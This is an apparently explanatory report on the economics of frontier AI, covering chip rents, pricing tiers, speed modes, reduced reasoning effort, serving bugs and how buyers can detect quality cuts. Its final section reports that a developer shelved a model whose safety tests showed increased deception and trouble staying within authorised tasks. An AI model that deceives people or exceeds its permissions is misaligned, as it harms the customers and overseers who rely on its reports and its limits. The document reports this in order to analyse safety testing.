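Frontier models can earn much more than the $15 million per megawatt in the table. Patel estimates that Anthropic makes up to $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers. At $50 million, the developer keeps $40 million after paying $10 million in rent, more than all the other layers before the software maker combined. It then spends much of that on research, an expense that a company hosting an open-weight model doesn't have.

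Rising rents are now moving some of this profit from developers to the owners of chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, and that new four- and five-year contracts were moving to $20–25 million. CoreWeave's average across its customers is still about $9 million, because most of them signed earlier. At $25 million, a frontier developer earning $50 million per megawatt still keeps half of it, but a company that hosts open-weight models and earns $15 million would lose money on any new capacity it rented.

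The theory that scarce compute puts a floor under prices will therefore be properly tested only as the old contracts run out. Hosts that renew at $20 million to $25 million have to raise token prices by a third to two thirds, or get that much more out of each chip. Through the autumn of 2026, efficiency gains had mostly outweighed higher chip rents, and Luna became 80% cheaper in a year when rents rose. If hosts have to raise their prices, OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to charge more too.

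## What competition in compute does to model quality

Chip rents rose during 2026 while list prices mostly fell, so developers may be giving customers less for their money in ways that a price list doesn't show. Quality can mean several things, and competition doesn't push them all in the same direction. It can mean the ability of the best model on sale, how much ability a given sum buys, or the speed and availability of the service. It also includes things that buyers can't easily see, such as how long a model reasons before answering, whether the developer has compressed it to save chips, how often it fails, and how thoroughly the developer tested it for safety.

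### How good to make the best model

Hao and Merrill work out how large a model a developer should train to make the most profit. They assume that each customer needs some minimum quality before paying for a model at all, so a better model wins new uses. The price of a token rises with quality and falls as the developer sells more:

price = ω × f(quality) − δ × tokens sold

Here ω is how much customers value quality, δ is how fast the price falls with volume, and f describes how quickly new uses appear as quality rises. In the middle version, f is a logarithm, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. In the most optimistic version, equal increases in quality add equal amounts to the price.

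Quality comes from a simplified scaling law:

quality = the smaller of a × N^α and b × D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, a and b measure how efficient the training methods are, and both exponents are about 0.3. Increasing only the parameters or only the text helps less and less. Training takes 6 × N × D operations and serving a token takes 2 × N, so a bigger model costs more to run as well as to train.

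The developer then only has to choose the model's size. For any given model, it sells tokens until one more would reduce its profit. It buys just enough training text to match the number of parameters, so the training cost grows with the square of the model's size. It makes the model larger until the extra gross profit no longer covers the extra training cost.

Suppose doubling a model's size adds 1 to the most that any customer will pay, and the price falls by 1 for each unit sold. The last column includes a rival open-weight model of size 2 that any company can run.

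| Size | Most any customer will pay | Cost to serve a unit | Training cost | Profit as the only seller | Profit against the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.77 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 17.06 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 4 | 16.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 11 | 2.00 | 16 | 4.25 | −11.75 |

A sole seller chooses size 2, because size 4 would add 2.19 to its gross profit but 3 to its training cost. If the price of compute halved, the best size in the table would become 4, and the training bill would rise from 1 to 2. If the developer had run out of training text, the amount of text would determine the best size, and cheaper chips would only lower the bill.

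In the middle version, the most profitable training budget grows by no more than 4.1-fold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that the industry's actual fivefold growth is too fast, but they are comparing growth in compute with a limit on growth in spending. Chips do about 1.37 times as much per dollar each year, so fivefold growth in compute needs only about 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is within the limit. That doesn't prove the spending is profitable, because the limit is an upper bound and Hao and Merrill think the true figure could be lower.

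They also assume a single seller and leave competition to later work, so the effect of competition is inferred from their model and is not one of their results. In the example, companies sell the open-weight model at its serving cost of 0.50. Customers will pay at most 1 more for a model of size 4, so its price can't exceed 1.50. At that price they buy 8.5 units, and the developer earns 0.50 on each after serving costs, for a total of 4.25, which just covers training. A developer that trains another model of size 2 earns nothing from it. With competition, the developer therefore trains a model twice as large and loses nearly all of its profit. Customers pay 1.50 for the larger model, compared with the 4.75 that the sole seller charged for the smaller one.

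If the open-weight model were already size 4, no larger model would pay for itself, and training would stop until compute got cheaper or methods improved. So rivals a step behind push the best model's quality up, but free models that have fully caught up could hold it down. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues reported a similar pattern for British companies in 2005, with patenting highest in industries with moderate competition.

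The frontier in 2026 looks much more like the case where rivals are a step behind, and the leaders still earn enough gross profit to pay for large training budgets. The economic model also leaves out that a better AI model helps its developer's own research, which would make a larger AI model worthwhile even for a sole seller.

### What a given sum buys

Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Much of the gain reaches customers through the cheaper models that every large developer now sells alongside its best one.

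Developers sell several tiers partly because customers value quality differently. Suppose a lawyer would pay $10 for a job done by a flagship model and $6 for the same job done by a small one, while five translators would each pay $2 for either. The flagship costs $1 per job to serve and the small model 20 cents. A developer that sells only the flagship charges $10 and makes $9 from the lawyer. If it adds the small model at $2, it makes $9 from the translators, but the lawyer can get $6 worth of work for $2, so the flagship's price has to fall to $6 to keep the lawyer from switching. The total profit is $14.

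The developer would earn more if its small model were bad at legal work. If the lawyer valued the small model at only $3, the flagship could sell for $9 and the total profit would be $17. A developer without rivals therefore has a reason to limit the quality of its small model. Competition removes that reason, because if a rival sells an equally good small model for 20 cents, the lawyer won't pay more than $4.20 for the flagship, whatever the developer does to its own small model.

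Selling models in tiers also saves chips. In the example, a translator who uses the small model takes up a fifth of the compute the flagship would need, and the developer can use the rest for work that pays more. Distillation makes small models cheap to develop once the flagship exists.

OpenAI's September 2026 line-up fits this reasoning. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects, Sol as the one for work that programmers and office staff do repeatedly, and Luna as the one for narrow jobs such as summaries. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, in the same range as small models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Both scored better than the GPT-5.6 versions they replaced. In July, OpenAI advised combining tiers, for example by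 having Sol plan a software change and Luna write and test it.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that AI companies, after years of competing to have the best model, were starting to compete on cost.

Mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship ability at a sixth of the cost, according to the headline of Martindale's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (4 September 2026). The headline doesn't identify the models or the test, and the figure's origin is unclear, so it is safer to treat it as a rough description than as a measurement.

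Cheaper models appear to offer much of the performance of the most expensive ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89% as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, at 40% of Fable 5.1's token price. Tunguz calculated that the six models that supplied 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in one August week reached about 77% of frontier performance. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.

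Percentages like these depend heavily on the test, as the October change to the Artificial Analysis index showed. A model that scores 90% as high as the leader may be able to do nearly all of one customer's work and almost none of another's.

A customer can often get more out of a cheap model than its benchmark score implies. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) rewrote the instructions for each model on a set of banking tasks, because the same instructions cause different models to fail in different ways. One set-up also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes the developers' time, and the method works only for customers who can tell successful runs from failed ones.

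### Speed and availability

Since 30 July 2026, OpenAI has offered a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, with no change in ability, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Fast mode costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Faster output costs more because it takes more chips to produce the same number of tokens. A chip works on many customers' requests at once, and adding requests raises its total output but slows each customer's response. For example, a set of chips might generate 40 tokens a second for each of 100 customers, or 100 tokens a second for each of 20, which would cut total output from 4,000 tokens a second to 2,000. At twice the price per token, the fast customers would bring in the same revenue per chip as the slow ones. OpenAI's prices would make sense if its chips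 work roughly this way.

If a job costs $4 in tokens and takes 25 minutes, Fast mode could cut it to 10 minutes for another $4. That is worth buying if the person waiting costs more than $16 an hour, but there is no reason to buy it for an agent that works overnight.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees 99.9% uptime and, for Sol, more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes the faster Ultrafast mode, which writes up to 750 tokens a second, as up to 14 times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, so customers who pay double for Fast mode are guaranteed only about 1.5 times the standard speed. If a customer's use of Fast mode rises too quickly, OpenAI may also move the extra requests to standard processing.

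Limited capacity restricts who can buy the fastest service. OpenAI opened Ultrafast to a small group of customers in August and plans to widen access as capacity grows. The service runs on chips from Cerebras, a company that specialises in fast inference. DeepSeek manages busy periods through pricing, charging twice as much for its models in peak hours, according to Franzen's price list.

### When a developer runs short of chips

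A developer that can't serve everybody could raise its prices until demand fell, but customers see a price rise immediately and can compare it with a rival's. It also has other options:

compute needed = customers × requests per customer × tokens per request × compute per token

Usage limits reduce the number of requests, and shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens per request. Routing requests to a smaller model, or storing the large model's parameters less precisely, reduces the compute per token. These options are especially tempting to developers who sell subscriptions, because subscribers pay nothing extra when they use the model more.

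Usage limits are the easiest to notice. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers because some were running Claude Code around the clock or sharing accounts. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Limits can also loosen without a change in the monthly fee. When OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra in July 2026, it kept subscribers' quotas the same but made each use of either model count for less.

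In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had failed for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A router can give most people a good answer for less compute, but users can't easily tell which model they got.

The best-documented case of shorter reasoning is Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026 that made the product worse:

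| Date | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted after an hour's break, but a bug kept deleting it on every later turn | Claude forgot why it had made its choices, and repeated itself | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to write at most 25 words between steps and usually 100 at the end | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation | 20 April |

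Anthropic said that high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, and that in its tests Claude was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster for most tasks. It had told users about the new default in the program, but most never changed it back. Anthropic called the decision the wrong trade-off, and on 23 April it reset every subscriber's usage limits. Companies that bought Claude directly for their own software were unaffected.

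Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model itself, which didn't change, but Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, which gave most users less reasoning. The change also saved compute when Anthropic was short of it, two months before the company took over all of Colossus 1. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that saving compute was the motive, and subscribers benefited because lower effort made their usage limits last longer. However, a developer with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to make the change.

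### The 2025 bugs

Anthropic blamed an earlier episode entirely on bugs. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up questions were likely to go to the same server.

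The other two faults began in late August on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. The shortcut sometimes dropped the most probable one, so Anthropic replaced it with the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The details support this, because putting Thai text into English answers would save little or no compute. But the compute shortage may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google to get enough capacity, and each kind needs its own software, which creates more places where bugs can go unnoticed. The faulty shortcut was meant to make the chips work faster.

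The company's own tests missed the problem for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Willison welcomed the detailed explanation but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably.

### How buyers can check

A buyer can run a fixed set of its own tasks every week and compare the success rates, but a small set reveals only large changes. If a model normally succeeds 80% of the time, a buyer needs about 290 tasks a week to have a good chance of noticing a fall to 70%, and about 2,900 to notice a fall to 77%. Even if every request misrouted in the first stage of the 2025 routing fault had failed, a buyer would have needed about 60,000 tasks a week to notice. Repeating the same tasks lowers these numbers somewhat.

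Shorter reasoning is easier to detect. A buyer that pays by the token can record how many tokens each answer uses and how long it takes, and a sudden fall in both on the same tasks suggests that something has changed. Buyers that set the reasoning effort themselves, instead of relying on the default, would have avoided the March 2026 change.

Comparing the same model from two sellers is another way to check quality. In the 2025 routing fault, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that sent the same tasks to all three could have noticed the difference at the end of August, before Anthropic had found the cause. Public incident logs come later, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marked the problem resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

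An open-weight model gives a buyer the most control, because a company that runs it on its own chips decides when it changes. That doesn't help a company that rents the model from a host, because the host could compress it without telling the company.

Competition protects buyers from hidden cuts in quality only if they notice the cuts and can switch to a better product. Programmers noticed in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic restored the old default in about five weeks. Individuals who ask a chatbot a few questions a day would probably not notice. During a chip shortage, rivals may be making similar cuts, which would give dissatisfied customers less reason to leave.

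### Safety testing

Safety tests are even harder for buyers to judge. Before releasing a model, developers check, among other things, whether it helps with dangerous projects, deceives people, or goes beyond the tasks it has permission to do. Testing for the last two is part of what the industry calls alignment.

Critics argue that rivalry shortens these tests. If a model stays ahead of the open-weight models for only about four months, an extra month of testing uses up a quarter of that time, and the developer loses sales while a rival sells its own new model. The developer bears the whole cost of the delay, but much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers, so a developer that cares only about profit will test less than the public would want. A delay also costs the developer more when its lead is shorter.

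OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for first place at the time, so rivalry doesn't always override safety tests. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

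The decision did limited harm to OpenAI's business. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for something better. The faults would also have put customers off. A company that lets an agent work on its files for hours doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's. The argument about rivalry applies more strongly to dangers that customers don't notice, such as help with building weapons.

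Outsiders also see only some of the decisions, because a developer has good reason to announce that it has held back a model but no reason to announce that it has cut a test short. One public cancellation is therefore little evidence of how often testing is cut short. Figures on how long each developer tested each model, and how many problems it knew about when it released the model, would be much better evidence.

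Plentiful compute may even make it easier to cancel a release. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks already has the next one under way and loses little by skipping one. A smaller developer that has used most of its chips for a single training run would lose far more, and would be under the most pressure to release a model that had failed its tests.
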